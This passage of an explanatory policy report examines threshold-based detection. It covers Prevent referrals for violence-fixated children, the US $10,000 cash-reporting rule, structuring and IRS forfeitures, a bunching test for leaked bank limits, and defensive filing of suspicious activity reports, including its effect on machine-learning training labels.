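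The alternative is a separate route for people who are fixated on violence but have no ideological cause. The Children's Commissioner proposes sending all children who may pose a risk of violence to local safeguarding teams as well as Prevent. According to LBC's *Children hooked on violence by social media*, these teams would assess each child, with help from counter-terrorism police where needed, and choose the right service. A child would not need an ideology to get help, though having one would affect the kind of help.

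A separate route could also give agencies one more place to send a case they don't want to keep. *Violence-fixated children referred to Prevent, and then sent back again* (Children's Commissioner for England, 2026) reports that at least 65% of the referrals from schools and colleges went back to education settings when police closed them. A new service would have to stay responsible for a child even when the child refused help, as the Southport attacker increasingly did.

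Whichever route the government chooses, it will need better criteria than a fascination with violence, because many teenagers watch violent videos or read about school shootings. Far fewer take a knife to school ten times, attack a pupil and say they meant to kill him. The police had recorded this behaviour in 2019, so giving more weight to violent acts would have helped in this case without flagging everyone with a disturbing search history.

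### What the government has changed

In January 2023, police had adopted a policy that requires closer supervision when someone is referred more than once. The Home Office also planned to replace its assessment tools in September 2024. After the attack, the Home Office and counter-terrorism police reviewed historical cases, as Westminster Brief's *Southport Inquiry* records. Ministers announced further reforms in December 2024. The Home Office has since set up a taskforce in response to the reviews, according to Civil Service World's *Home Office creates cross-government taskforce to bolster Prevent programme* (2026).

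The clearest change in the figures is the rise in referrals, from 6,922 in the year to March 2024 to 8,778 the next year. BBC News' *Record referrals to Prevent anti-terror programme* reports a sharp rise in concerns about violent fixation after the Southport attack. The increase could mean that teachers are recognising danger earlier, or that the attack has made them more anxious about the same behaviour, but it doesn't show that police are making better decisions.

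Some evidence suggests that cases without a clear ideology are less likely to be turned away than they were in 2017–18. People whose ideology was mixed or unclear were then at most an eighth as likely to receive support as those with an Islamist or right-wing ideology. In 2024–25, Channel was about a quarter as likely to adopt referrals with no identified ideology as other referrals. But the categories have changed, and the two sets of figures measure slightly different outcomes, so the gap may not have narrowed.

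The Home Office's *Individuals referred to Prevent* announces figures for the year to March 2026, which will cover a full year after the learning review. These figures could show whether police now send more of these cases to Channel, but not whether the people police turn away are dangerous. The Inquiry's second phase is examining how to prevent attacks by "violence-fixated individuals", according to Serjeants' Inn Chambers, whose barristers took part in the first phase.

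## The $10,000 cash-reporting rule and the offence of staying below it

American banks must report cash transactions over $10,000 to the government. This rule is far more exact than Prevent's, which left officers to decide for themselves what counted as an ideology. But the limit is public, so anyone can try to stay below it. Congress therefore made deliberate avoidance a crime. The tax agency then took millions of dollars from shops, restaurants and other businesses in cases where auditors found no evidence of any other offence.

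### From reporting cash to punishing avoidance

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to help the government detect crime by reporting cash transactions, and in 1972 the Treasury set the threshold at $10,000. A currency transaction report names the person who handled the cash and anyone he was acting for, with details such as their addresses and taxpayer numbers. The report isn't an accusation, because the bank files one for a $40,000 cash deposit whether the customer is a car dealer or a drug dealer.

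By the mid-1980s, as Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer recount in *Searching for Smurfs* (2025), criminals were structuring their transactions to avoid the reports, and Congress made this a crime in 1986. The next year the Treasury told banks to add together same-day cash transactions when they knew the same person was behind them.

To win a structuring case, the government has to prove that the person:

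1. split up transactions,
2. knew that banks had to report cash above $10,000, and
3. meant to avoid the report.

The government doesn't have to prove that the money came from crime. In 1994 the Supreme Court held that the government had to show that the person knew structuring was illegal, but Congress removed that requirement by deleting the word "willfully" from the statute.

The offence therefore covers people whose money is legal. A baker who deposits $9,500 because that is what she took in that week has broken no law. If she took in $10,500 and holds back $1,000 to avoid the form, she has committed a crime, even if she pays all her taxes. Her bank statement shows a $9,500 deposit in both cases. If most people who avoid the form have legal money, deposits just under $10,000 can be a fairly good indicator of structuring but a poor one of laundering.

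There is still a good argument for the offence. Without it, the reporting rule would be close to voluntary for anyone willing to make several trips to the bank. In interviews for GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), officials from most law enforcement agencies said that criminals know about the rule and change their behaviour to avoid it. Many of them saw this as useful, because avoiding one report can lead to another. A bank that suspects structuring must file a suspicious activity report, though honest customers can trigger these reports too. Financial institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of structuring in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023.

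### Seizures from small businesses

The government can take money involved in structuring through civil forfeiture, without convicting the owner or even charging him with a crime. In fiscal years 2012 to 2015, criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) seized assets worth $130.6 million this way in cases where structuring was the main legal ground.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) audits the IRS. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) examined a random sample of 306 of the 431 investigations that led to such seizures in the first three of those years.

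| What the auditors found | Investigations |
|---|---|
| Money from a legal source, with no other illegal activity found | 252 |
| Money from an illegal source, or other illegal activity | 26 |
| Not enough information to tell | 23 |
| Dropped because the case didn't fit the audit's criteria | 5 |

The auditors could determine the source of the money in 278 cases, and in 252 of them (91%) it was legal. Even if all 23 unclear cases had involved crime, the legal share would have been 84%. The IRS established tax violations in 21 of the 252 cases. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million.

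Most of these owners had probably committed the offence as Congress defined it. In 141 of the 229 interviews for which the auditors received records, the owner knew that large cash transactions required some kind of form and admitted keeping transactions under $10,000 on purpose. These admissions call for some caution, because agents told only five of the 229 people about rights such as the right to remain silent. But they suggest that the pattern of deposits was a reasonably good sign of structuring. It was a much worse sign of the crimes that the reporting rule exists to find. Only 47 of the 278 cases, or 17%, involved tax violations, an illegal source or other illegal activity.

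Some of the evidence was weak even as evidence of structuring. TIGTA reviewed warrant applications or similar documents for 235 investigations. In 89% of them, agents listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000, but 29% also included transactions above $10,000, which someone trying to avoid a report would be unlikely to make. In 54 interviews, the owner gave a reasonable explanation, for instance that an insurance policy restricted how much cash the business could handle. In 43 of these cases, the auditors found no evidence that investigators had considered the explanation. Agents usually asked for it only after they had taken the money, so the judge who approved the seizure hadn't heard it.

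The 91% figure is limited because the auditors counted money as legal when they found no evidence of crime, and the IRS generally did not refer these cases for a tax audit that might have found some. TIGTA thought the pattern of deposits in many cases might indicate tax avoidance. The sample also covered only civil seizures made mainly for structuring. Prosecutors may have pursued drug dealers and professional launderers under other laws, so the figure doesn't show what share of all structurers have legal money.

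Investigators had practical reasons to pursue these cases. Some federal prosecutors promoted what they called "quick hit" seizures, in which the government took the money early and negotiated a settlement. Owners rarely fought back, and only one of the 252 took her case to a judgment. She won because the government had missed a filing deadline. Agencies that helped with a case could also ask for a share of the proceeds. By September 2015, state, local and other federal agencies had received $25.3 million of the $57.5 million forfeited since the start of fiscal year 2012. Agencies could gain as much from seizing a grocer's cash as a launderer's, though this doesn't prove that money influenced which cases they chose.

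Richard Weber, the head of the IRS's criminal investigators, replied that his staff had never violated the structuring laws, which do not distinguish between legal and illegal money, according to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*. The auditors did not dispute that the law allowed the seizures. They objected that the IRS's own manual gave the purpose of the seizure programme as disrupting criminal enterprises, and that most of the cases were unrelated to such enterprises. The investigators had come to target structuring itself, which had originally served as a sign that someone might be a criminal.

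The IRS had already changed its policy by the time of the audit. In October 2014 it announced that it would no longer seize money from a legal source for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. Investigations with such seizures had already fallen from 241 in fiscal year 2012 to 171 in 2014, and they fell to 22 in 2015. The Justice Department announced a similar policy in March 2015.

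Either agency could have reversed its policy, so members of Congress tried to put the limit into law. They reintroduced the RESPECT Act four days after the audit came out (Money Laundering News, 2017). Its main provisions became part of the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. The IRS may now seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or if the owner structured it to conceal another crime. Structuring money from a legal source to avoid a report is still an offence.

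### Secret limits and how to test for a leak

Banks also set their own secret limits to decide which transactions raise an alert. In the United States, they generally set these below $10,000 to catch people who are avoiding the public limit.

Launderers can't easily stay just below a bank's secret limit, and the bank can change it without waiting for a new regulation. But the government can't prosecute customers for avoiding a limit they have never heard of. The limit can also leak, since bank employees have helped criminals launder money in several cases. The bank may then go on trusting an alert that the criminals it most wants to catch have learned to avoid.

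Jensen and colleagues devised a way to check for this using only the sizes of transactions. If launderers know the limit, there should be too many transactions just below it and too few just above. Economists call this bunching, and they have long used it to study taxpayers who report incomes just under the point where a higher rate begins. The test has four steps:

1. Take the logarithm of each transaction's size and subtract the logarithm of the limit, so that the limit sits at zero. Transaction sizes are very uneven, with many small ones and a few huge ones, and the logarithms often form something close to a bell curve.
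2. Sort the results into bins of equal width and count the share of transactions in each.
3. Leave out the bins near the limit and fit a smooth curve to the rest. The curve gives an estimate of how many transactions would fall near the limit if nobody were avoiding it.
4. Add the excess below the limit to the shortfall above it.

Suppose a bank has a secret limit of $5,000 and records 10,000 transactions. On a logarithmic scale, the range from $2,500 to $5,000 is as wide as the range from $5,000 to $10,000, because the amount doubles across each.

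| Size of transaction | Curve predicts | Bank records | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,500 to $5,000 | 1,200 | 1,260 | 60 too many |
| $5,000 to $10,000 | 900 | 870 | 30 too few |

The excess and the shortfall add up to 90, or 0.9% of all transactions. The bank would see this total if 30 customers had each split one transaction in two, because each split removes one transaction above the limit and adds two below it.

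The bank would still have to check whether chance could explain the result. With 10,000 transactions, random variation in the two counts would typically shift the total by about 46 in either direction even if the curve were right, so a total of 90 is suggestive but not conclusive. With 250,000 transactions in the same proportions, the total would be 2,250 and the typical random variation only about 230, so chance would be a very poor explanation.

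Jensen and colleagues measure this uncertainty by drawing a new sample from the bank's transactions 10,000 times, refitting the curve and recalculating the total each time. They treat the result as a sign of structuring only if at least 95% of the totals are above zero.

### What a Danish bank's data showed

To find out how much structuring the test could detect, the researchers created two artificial sets of 50,000 and 250,000 transactions and split some of the larger transactions into smaller ones. When they split 0.5% of all transactions, the test detected it in both sets. When they split only 0.1%, the test missed it in the smaller set but detected it in two of three versions of the larger set. The versions differed in how far above the limit the researchers assumed people would bother to split transactions.

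They then applied the test to real transactions from 2019 at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients, where Jensen works. They examined two types of transaction but did not disclose the types or the limits. Neither showed evidence of structuring. The closest result was an excess of 0.12% for the more common type, but the uncertainty range extended to just below zero.

This is mildly reassuring about leaks, but the test depends on two assumptions that the researchers did not check. It assumes that launderers don't split the very largest transactions, and that they stay close to the limit because much smaller amounts would mean more transactions and more trouble. More cautious launderers would not produce the pile-up that the test is meant to detect.

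The curve also fitted the real data less well than the artificial data. For the rarer type of transaction, one version of the test gave a total of −3.2%. Structuring can't produce a negative total, so the curve must have been wrong by about that much or more. In the simulations, splitting 0.5% of the same type of transaction produced a total of only about 1%. An error this large could hide that much structuring, so the test was probably less sensitive on the real data than in the simulations.

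A second check has a similar weakness. The bank stopped using one of the limits in 2020 or 2021, and the researchers compared transaction sizes in the month before with those in the same period a year later. If launderers had been staying below the limit, the pattern might have changed once it was gone. The researchers found no significant difference. But if the bank handled these transactions at the same rate as in 2019, each sample contained only about 4,200. A comparison of that size would usually miss a shift affecting less than about 3% of transactions. Launderers also might not have known that the limit was gone.

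Even a perfect test would show only whether people were avoiding the limit, not whether transactions above it were more likely to involve laundering, or how much laundering went through smaller transactions, other banks or other kinds of payment. A secret limit could still be a poor way to find criminals. Jensen and colleagues accept that their result cannot prove that the bank's monitoring works.

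### A limit that inflation has lowered

Inflation has also lowered the public limit in real terms, regardless of what criminals do. It has stayed at $10,000 since 1972. According to GAO, it would have had to reach about $72,880 by 2023 to keep pace with inflation.

This is an example of drift, because the unchanged limit now catches much more ordinary business. The number of reports rose from 12.9 million in fiscal year 2002 to 20.9 million in 2023. Inflation probably explains part of the increase, although some bankers pointed to better software for adding up a day's transactions. It is also likely that a larger number of honest businesses now have takings close to the limit, so a $9,500 deposit is a weaker sign of structuring than it was in 1972.

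Investigators look at few of the reports. Between fiscal years 2014 and 2023, financial institutions filed about 167 million, and law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them in the main government database. Some agencies also keep copies in their own systems. When GAO counted those copies too, it found that agencies opened less than 3% of the 167 million in 2023.

These figures are a rough guide to how useful the reports are. If an IRS investigator loads a page that includes a report, the report counts as opened even if the investigator never reads it. An investigator can also read a report's main details in a list of search results without opening it. Agencies mostly search the reports for people they already suspect. Nobody can tell in advance which reports will name a future suspect, so a low rate of use doesn't make the unused reports worthless.

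In GAO's survey, an estimated 91% of agencies said the cash reports were important to their investigations or prosecutions. However, 64% said they could have worked about as efficiently with suspicious activity reports instead. Few agencies track what the cash reports lead to. The IRS does, and it traced an average of about 35 cases a year to them between 2020 and 2022.

GAO recommended that the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, reduce the number of unused reports, for example by raising the limit or exempting more low-risk businesses. FinCEN agreed. A $20,000 limit would have cut the number of reports in 2023 by 65%, and a limit adjusted for inflation would have cut it by at least 90%. Of the 13 banks and credit unions interviewed, six suggested a limit between $15,000 and $30,000, and two wanted $100,000 or more.

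But an estimated 76% of police agencies thought a higher limit would make it harder for them to fight crime. Homeland Security investigators added that it could be harder to prove that a suspect knew about a new limit. Data on how agencies use the reports don't clearly support either side. In 2023 agencies opened 3.4% of the reports on transactions above $50,000 and 2.2% of those on smaller ones, so they were a little more likely to open a report on a larger transaction. But because there are so many small transactions, most of the reports they opened were for $20,000 or less.

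A higher limit would let launderers deposit more cash without a report, but fewer honest businesses would make deposits close enough to the limit to look suspicious. Exempting well-established restaurants and petrol stations would avoid some of this trade-off. Officials from three federal agencies, including the IRS's criminal investigators, supported exempting more low-risk cash businesses.

### Lower limits near the Mexican border

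In March 2025 FinCEN lowered the cash-reporting threshold from $10,000 to $200 for money services businesses in 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas, to help investigators find money from Mexican drug cartels (FinCEN (2025)). These businesses cash cheques, exchange currency and send money abroad.

Businesses challenged the order in court. In September 2025 FinCEN replaced it with one that raised the limit to $1,000 but added parts of Arizona, and in March 2026 it added New Mexico. In July 2026 a federal appeals court upheld an injunction that exempts businesses in the Southern District of California, according to the accounting firm BDO (2026). The latest order runs from 3 September 2026 to 1 March 2027 and covers transactions between $1,000 and $10,000 in parts of eight counties in Texas and New Mexico (Orrick, *FinCEN reissues geographic targeting order for money services businesses along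 southwest border*, 2026).

GAO's figures offer some support for focusing on these businesses. In 2023 agencies opened 9.8% of the reports that money services businesses had filed since fiscal year 2019, compared with 2.7% of those from banks and credit unions. But nearly all of those reports concerned transactions above $10,000, so they are little help in judging how useful a report on a $1,500 transaction would be.

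A lower limit makes splitting money more laborious. Someone with $30,000 would need more than 30 transactions to stay below $1,000, compared with four to stay below $10,000. But the order covers only certain businesses in certain ZIP codes, and a launderer may find it easier than a local worker to go elsewhere. Wimer (2025), writing for the Institute for Justice, a law firm that opposes the orders, notes that many customers have no bank account and use these businesses to cash their pay cheques or send money to relatives. A $1,000 limit is low enough to include many ordinary wage payments. When FinCEN announced the latest order, it said the order would help investigators develop leads, but it did not say how many leads or convictions the earlier orders had produced.

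## Suspicious activity reports filed to protect the bank

The $10,000 rule requires no judgment from a bank, which just adds up the cash and files the form. Launderers can also add up the cash and stay under the limit, so in 1996 the United States introduced the suspicious activity report, a confidential report that a bank or similar firm must file when it suspects a crime. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, explains that the authorities left "suspicious" vague on purpose, so that launderers could not rely on simple rules to avoid a report. The vagueness also leaves banks unsure what to report. A bank that worries about missing something can protect itself by reporting transactions it doesn't really suspect, a practice known as defensive filing.

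### From an alert to a police database

Suppose that the owner of a nail salon receives six transfers from strangers in one week and sends most of the money abroad. At an American bank, her case would go roughly like this:

1. Monitoring software compares the transfers with its rules, or with her past behaviour, and raises an alert.
2. An analyst looks at the account and at what the bank knows about her business, then closes the alert or passes it on.
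3. A compliance officer decides whether to report her. Filling in the form takes between half an hour and three hours.
4. The report goes to FinCEN, as the cash reports do. The bank may not tell the customer.
5. Police, prosecutors and tax investigators can find the report when they search FinCEN's database. They may build a case on it or never open it, and the bank seldom learns which.

The compliance officer is supposed to ask whether the transfers look like a crime, but she also has a reason to ask whether the regulator would fine the bank for not reporting them. In clear cases the two questions have the same answer. The answers differ when the transfers are probably innocent but resemble a pattern that got another bank into trouble. Reporting the salon owner takes an hour or two of work. If the officer closes the alert and the owner turns out to be laundering drug money, an examiner could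 find the closed alert in the bank's files.

The government doesn't fine a bank for reporting an innocent customer, and American law shields the bank from lawsuits by the customers it reports, as Unger and van Waarden (2009) note in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*. Most innocent customers never find out they were reported, but Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate, did.

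Better feedback might help the officer focus on crime. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (Goldar, Sandve and Jullum, 2026) cites a 2019 British review which found that firms without clear feedback tend to file reports mainly to show that they are complying.

### Why higher fines can make reports less useful

Takáts treats reporting as a game between a bank and the government. The bank can pay to monitor a transfer, which gives it a high or low signal of whether the transfer is laundering, though the signal is sometimes wrong. The bank then decides whether to report. The government sees only whether there is a report, because a short form can't convey everything the bank knows. It chooses the probability that it will investigate. If it proves laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank.

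The following example uses his formulas with invented numbers. A bank handles 10,000 transfers, of which 100 are laundering, and its signal is right 90% of the time.

| Signal | Laundering | Legal | Chance that a transfer is laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| Low | 10 | 8,910 | 0.11% |

In the model, the government's best policy is to investigate each transfer at a rate proportional to the chance that the transfer is money laundering. Suppose the rate is six times that chance. If the bank reports only transfers with a high signal, the government investigates 50% of the reported transfers and about 0.67% of the others.

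Now suppose that filing a report costs the bank $50. If it stays silent about a transfer with a low signal, its expected fine is

0.0011 × 0.0067 × the fine.

With a fine of $1 million, the expected loss is about $7.50, so the bank saves money by not reporting. With a fine of $10 million, it is about $75, so the bank reports a transfer that it believes is almost certainly legal. The bank starts reporting such transfers at a fine of about $6.6 million. It reports transfers with a high signal under either fine, because even the $1 million fine gives an expected loss of about $560.

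The fine can also be too low. If monitoring costs $1 per transfer, a fine below about $106,000 will not make the bank monitor and report as the government wants. The table shows what happens at three levels of the fine.

| Fine for a missed case | What the bank does | Reports | Investigations | Laundering cases proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Doesn't monitor | 0 | 600 | 6 |
| $1 million | Reports high signals only | 1,080 | 600 | 45 |
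| $10 million | Reports everything | 10,000 | 600 | 6 |

The government carries out 600 investigations each time. When the bank reports every transfer, it still has its signals, but its reports no longer convey them. Investigators therefore pick transfers at random and do no better than they would with no reports.

### Lower fines, a safe harbour and a fee for reporting

Takáts's most direct remedy is to lower the fines. He also argues that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful, because the government then has more reason to investigate transfers, including those the bank didn't report. This raises the bank's risk even if the fine stays the same. If the harm in the example rose by half, the bank would start reporting everything at a fine of $4.4 million instead of $6.6 million. Takáts therefore thought that the higher fines after the September 11 attacks might have been "intuitive,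 but mistaken".

He also suggests a safe harbour, in which supervisors promise banks with a good reporting record that they will not fine them for some period.

His third proposal is to charge banks a fee for each report, which makes more sense once technology has made reporting cheap. If software cut the cost of a report from $50 to $5, the $1 million fine that had worked well would now make the bank report everything, because $5 is less than the expected fine of $7.50. A $45 fee would bring the cost back to $50 and restore the bank's earlier incentives. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, since the fee is meant to make banks consider whether each report is worth filing.

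A fee would be hard to set. In the example, a fee above about $510, on top of the original $50 cost, would stop the bank from reporting even the transfers with a high signal. To choose the right fee or fine, the government would have to know what monitoring costs the bank and how accurate the bank's signals are, and banks have little reason to be candid about either.

The model also assumes that the government learns nothing from a report except that the bank filed one. Real reports contain names, amounts and a written account, and investigators can search them. A million reports about other people don't much hinder a detective searching for one suspect's name. Defensive reports do more damage when investigators use reports to find suspects they don't already know about, because then somebody has to decide which reports to read.

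### American and Dutch evidence

Takáts tested his model against American figures, which moved roughly as it predicts. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN worried that institutions were filing "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

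FinCEN's complaint is good evidence that defensive filing existed. The trends are much weaker evidence that defensive filing caused prosecutions to fall, because other changes could also explain the fall. For example, investigators may have moved from laundering cases to terrorism after September 2001.

Unger and van Waarden compared the United States with the Netherlands, where banks faced far smaller penalties. American regulators had fined individual banks between $24 million and $80 million. The maximum Dutch fine was €150,000, and prosecutors settled about three quarters of the cases that reached them for between €175 and €11,250. Both countries had moved from fixed criteria towards letting banks judge for themselves what to report.

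Reports by American banks and similar institutions rose from 163,000 in 2000 to 649,000 in 2007. Dutch reports, excluding those from money transfer firms, fell from 50,631 in 2005 to 25,093 in 2007. The Dutch intelligence unit judged 48% of the banks' reports in 2007 to be suspicious, and convictions for laundering rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007. The Dutch figures are what Takáts would expect of a country with low fines.

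However, the Dutch government also raised one of the amounts that triggered a bank report from €10,000 to €15,000 in 2005, which would have reduced the number of reports regardless of the fines. The 48% figure partly reflects the unit's own work, since it could compare each report with police and tax records. Unger and van Waarden think legal culture matters too. They describe American regulation as adversarial and Dutch regulation as informal and cooperative, and doubt that the United States could simply adopt Dutch fines.

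Dutch enforcement has since become tougher. Prosecutors reached a €775 million settlement with ING in 2018 and a €480 million settlement with ABN AMRO in 2021, both over failures to prevent money laundering. The Dutch central bank, DNB, has reported that the number of unusual transactions reported by banks has "risen sharply" as they try harder to comply. Vixio's *The Fight Against Money Laundering Needs More Focus, Acknowledges DNB* (2022) says that DNB called for a more risk-based approach in September 2022. If Dutch culture was the main reason for the banks' earlier restraint, that restraint did not last under tougher enforcement. But the rise doesn't show that the new reports are worse, because the banks may have missed a great deal before.

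### Two studies of Italy

Italy provides more detailed evidence, but the two main studies seem to disagree. In *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?*, dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) studied the years 2009 to 2012, after Italy had asked banks to rely more on their own judgement of risk. They concluded that banks had begun to report on weaker evidence. The Italian intelligence unit dismissed 7.5% of the laundering reports it analysed in 2008. The share rose to 20.7% in 2009, then fell to 13.1% in 2010 and 4.0% in 2011.

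The rise fits the crying-wolf theory, but the fall is harder to explain. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues attribute the fall to a new computer system that helped the unit process its reports. If a computer system can change the dismissal rate that much, the rate depends on how the unit handles reports as well as on their quality.

They could not observe how much evidence banks required to file a report, so they inferred it from the number of reports relative to local crimes such as drug trafficking and robbery. A rise in reports per crime would therefore look like a lower standard of evidence, even if banks had simply become better at noticing laundering. Their conclusion that banks missed fewer launderers came from their model, because they had no data on missed cases.

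In the same model, deterrence depends on how much laundering money raises a criminal's chance of being reported. In the earlier example, a bank that reports only high signals reports 90% of the laundering transfers and 10% of the legal ones, so laundering raises the chance by 80 percentage points. If the bank reports everyone, laundering makes no difference to the chance. The model overstates the danger of reporting everyone, because it treats a report as equally harmful to the innocent and the guilty, when a report on an innocent customer usually leads to nothing.

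Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, found less reason for concern. They followed 736 Italian banks in 2012 and 2013, 325 of which the authorities inspected. To isolate the effect of an inspection, they compared the change in reporting at inspected banks with the change at similar uninspected banks. An inspection raised the number of reports by about 18%. The increase came mainly from banks that the authorities later took action against, such as by issuing a reprimand or proposing a fine.

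The intelligence unit rates each report for risk. After an inspection, the numbers of high-rated and low-rated reports rose by about the same amount, so the share with high ratings did not change significantly. That share should have fallen if the banks had been filing extra reports only to raise their totals.

Banks also rate the risk of each report they file. After an inspection, the share they rated as high risk rose by about 7 percentage points, but the unit's ratings showed no clear improvement. Gara and colleagues note that the banks may have believed they were finding riskier cases, or may have wanted to look more diligent.

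This is the strongest of the studies, although the authorities did not choose banks for inspection at random. All four researchers also worked for the Bank of Italy, which carried out many of the inspections. A high rating from the unit is only a proxy for crime. Still, the unit had no obvious reason to rate the additional reports generously.

The study doesn't refute Takáts, because his model predicts that pressure helps at first and does harm only above a certain level. Italian banks in 2012 may have been below it. But this also makes the model hard to test. Whether stricter enforcement produces better or worse reports, a supporter can say that fines were still low enough or had become too high. A convincing test would have to estimate the turning point in advance.

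### Why 80% of investigations doesn't mean 80% of reports

American institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023, according to FinCEN's review of that year. Defenders of the system can point out that, according to the IRS, the primary subject was associated with such a report in nearly 80% of its criminal investigations.

The 80% figure is the share of investigations that had a report. To measure how useful the reports are, we would need the share of reports that helped an investigation. Suppose the IRS investigates 2,500 people in a year, and 2,000 of them (80%) have five reports each. Those 10,000 reports would be about 0.2% of the 4.6 million filed in a year. The share of useful reports would be higher, because the FBI, local police and other agencies also use them, but the 80% figure is compatible with almost any share.

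The share of people under investigation who have a report could even rise as the reports became less informative. If banks reported every customer, that share would be 100%.

An association also doesn't mean the report helped. An investigator may open a case because of a tip from a former employee and find the report later. A bank may file a report because it has received a subpoena about the customer, in which case the investigation led to the report. People who move large sums through many accounts are more likely to attract both reports and tax investigators, so some overlap would occur even if nobody read the reports.

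The IRS figure does show that banks have often noticed the people IRS investigators pursue, and a figure of 5% would be worrying. To estimate the share of useful reports, the government could follow a random sample of reports for several years, recording whether anyone opened each one and whether it contributed something new to a case.

### Training software on filed reports

Defensive reporting can carry over into machine learning. Banks would ideally train their software on confirmed cases of laundering, but there are too few. Goldar and colleagues explain that banks typically train it to predict which cases the bank will report. One of their examples is *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning* (2020), in which Jullum and colleagues used data from Norway's largest bank. Their model learns from transactions the bank reported in the past to estimate the probability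 that a transaction should be reported.

This choice is understandable because staff have reviewed the reported cases and found them suspicious, which makes a report better evidence than an automatic alert. The software can also save analysts a lot of time by sending them fewer alerts that they would only close. But if staff report some customers to protect the bank, the software will learn to flag those customers too.

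The earlier example shows why the bank might not notice. When it reported only transfers with a high signal, it filed 1,080 reports, of which 90 concerned laundering. If it grows nervous and also reports 2,000 of the transfers with a low signal, about two of these will be laundering. That makes 3,080 reports, of which about 92 concern laundering, so the share falls from 8.3% to 3.0%. Software that predicted the bank's reports perfectly would score 100% before and after the change.

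Goldar and colleagues tried a label that required more action from the firm. They used claims made to Fremtind, a large Norwegian insurer, between 2020 and 2025. A criminal can launder money through insurance by, for example, insuring a stolen car and claiming for damage to it, so that the payout looks legitimate. They counted a claim as laundering only if Fremtind had both refused to pay it and reported the customer to the authorities. There were 148 such claims.

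An insurer can't refuse a claim only because it suspects laundering, since a refusal would tip off the customer. It can refuse if it also suspects fraud, so all 148 claims involved suspected fraud. In one, a customer claimed for damage to a sports car worth about $80,000. Someone had tampered with the engraved chassis number, and the car's electronics carried the number of a vehicle reported stolen abroad.

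The researchers trained the software in three ways and tested it on later claims. They measured what share of laundering cases it ranked among the top 2%, 4% and 6% of claims, then averaged the three results, counting the 4% level twice. Picking claims at random would find about 4% of the cases.

| What the software learned from | Laundering cases found |
|---|---|
| The laundering cases alone | 53% |
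| Laundering and fraud cases as separate categories | 58% |
| Laundering and fraud cases as one category | 65% |

The third version also learned from 3,382 claims that Fremtind had investigated for fraud without reporting any laundering. Its label was a less direct measure of laundering, yet it found more laundering cases, probably because 148 examples are too few to learn from. In the most recent of the four test periods, though, the version with separate categories did slightly better.

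Software can find a large share of laundering cases even when those cases make up a small share of its flags. If the software worked equally well on one claim from each of Fremtind's 850,000 or so customers, staff would have to review about 34,000 claims to find 96 of the 148 cases, or about one case for every 350 claims reviewed. That may be reasonable if a review takes a few minutes.

In some ways, a refused claim is a better label than a filed report. Refusal stops the payment, and the customer knows about it and can object, so Fremtind is less likely to refuse a claim just to look compliant. However, Fremtind has a different reason to refuse claims, because it keeps the money. If handlers began refusing more doubtful claims to save money, the software would learn that pattern too.

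The label also falls short of proof of a crime. Goldar and colleagues searched public court records and found no prosecution for money laundering in any of the 148 cases. The evidence varied between cases. In one, the investigator inferred an illegal source of income from tax and debt records and considered it unnecessary to ask for bank statements. Fremtind never investigated 99.9% of its claims, so any launderer it missed counts as an honest customer in both the training and test data. Similarly, a bank that blocks a suspicious payment may never learn whether the payment was criminal.

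### The 2025 guidance and the 2026 proposal

American regulators have started to address defensive filing directly. In October 2025 FinCEN and the federal banking regulators published answers to common questions about suspicious activity reports:

- A bank doesn't have to report a customer just because her cash transactions are close to $10,000. It needs some reason to suspect that she is trying to avoid the cash report.
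- After reporting a customer, a bank doesn't have to carry out a separate review to see whether the suspicious activity has continued.
- A bank doesn't have to write down its reasons for not filing a report.

If an officer has to write a memo to justify closing an alert, filing the report may be hardly any more work. In the earlier example, suppose a report costs $50 and a memo costs $40. Filing then costs only $10 more than not filing, so the bank starts to report everything once the fine reaches about $1.3 million, instead of $6.6 million. Dropping the memo would make filing more expensive relative to not filing, as one of Takáts's reporting fees would, but without charging anybody.

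But the guidance doesn't reduce the penalty for missing a launderer. A cautious bank may keep writing memos, because a memo is its best defence if a customer it didn't report turns out to be a criminal.

In April 2026 FinCEN proposed to judge banks' anti-laundering programmes by their effectiveness. This is sensible, because a bank can have complete files, trained staff and a report for every awkward alert, and still tell the police nothing they can use. But examiners can't see how much laundering a bank has prevented, so they will have to use some other measure, and banks can aim to do well on that measure instead of preventing laundering.

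Suppose examiners look at the share of a bank's reports that investigators use. A bank files 1,000 reports, and investigators use 50 of them, or 5%. The bank then stops filing the 500 it is least sure about, including five that investigators would have used. Investigators now use 45 of 500 reports, or 9%. The bank looks almost twice as effective, but investigators have lost five leads. That may be worthwhile if it saves enough work, but an examiner can't judge that from the percentage alone.

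The bank could also raise its percentage by focusing its reports on customers it has already received subpoenas about. Investigators are very likely to look at those reports, but they are the least likely to reveal a new suspect. Counting convictions would similarly favour simple frauds with an obvious culprit over complicated laundering schemes that take years to prove.

A vague standard can also lead banks to file more reports. Unger and van Waarden argue that when American regulators gave banks more discretion, banks became less certain of what would get them fined and filed more. They also predicted that lawsuits might gradually lead courts to replace that discretion with precise rules. If banks don't know what examiners will accept as effective, many may again decide that filing is safest.

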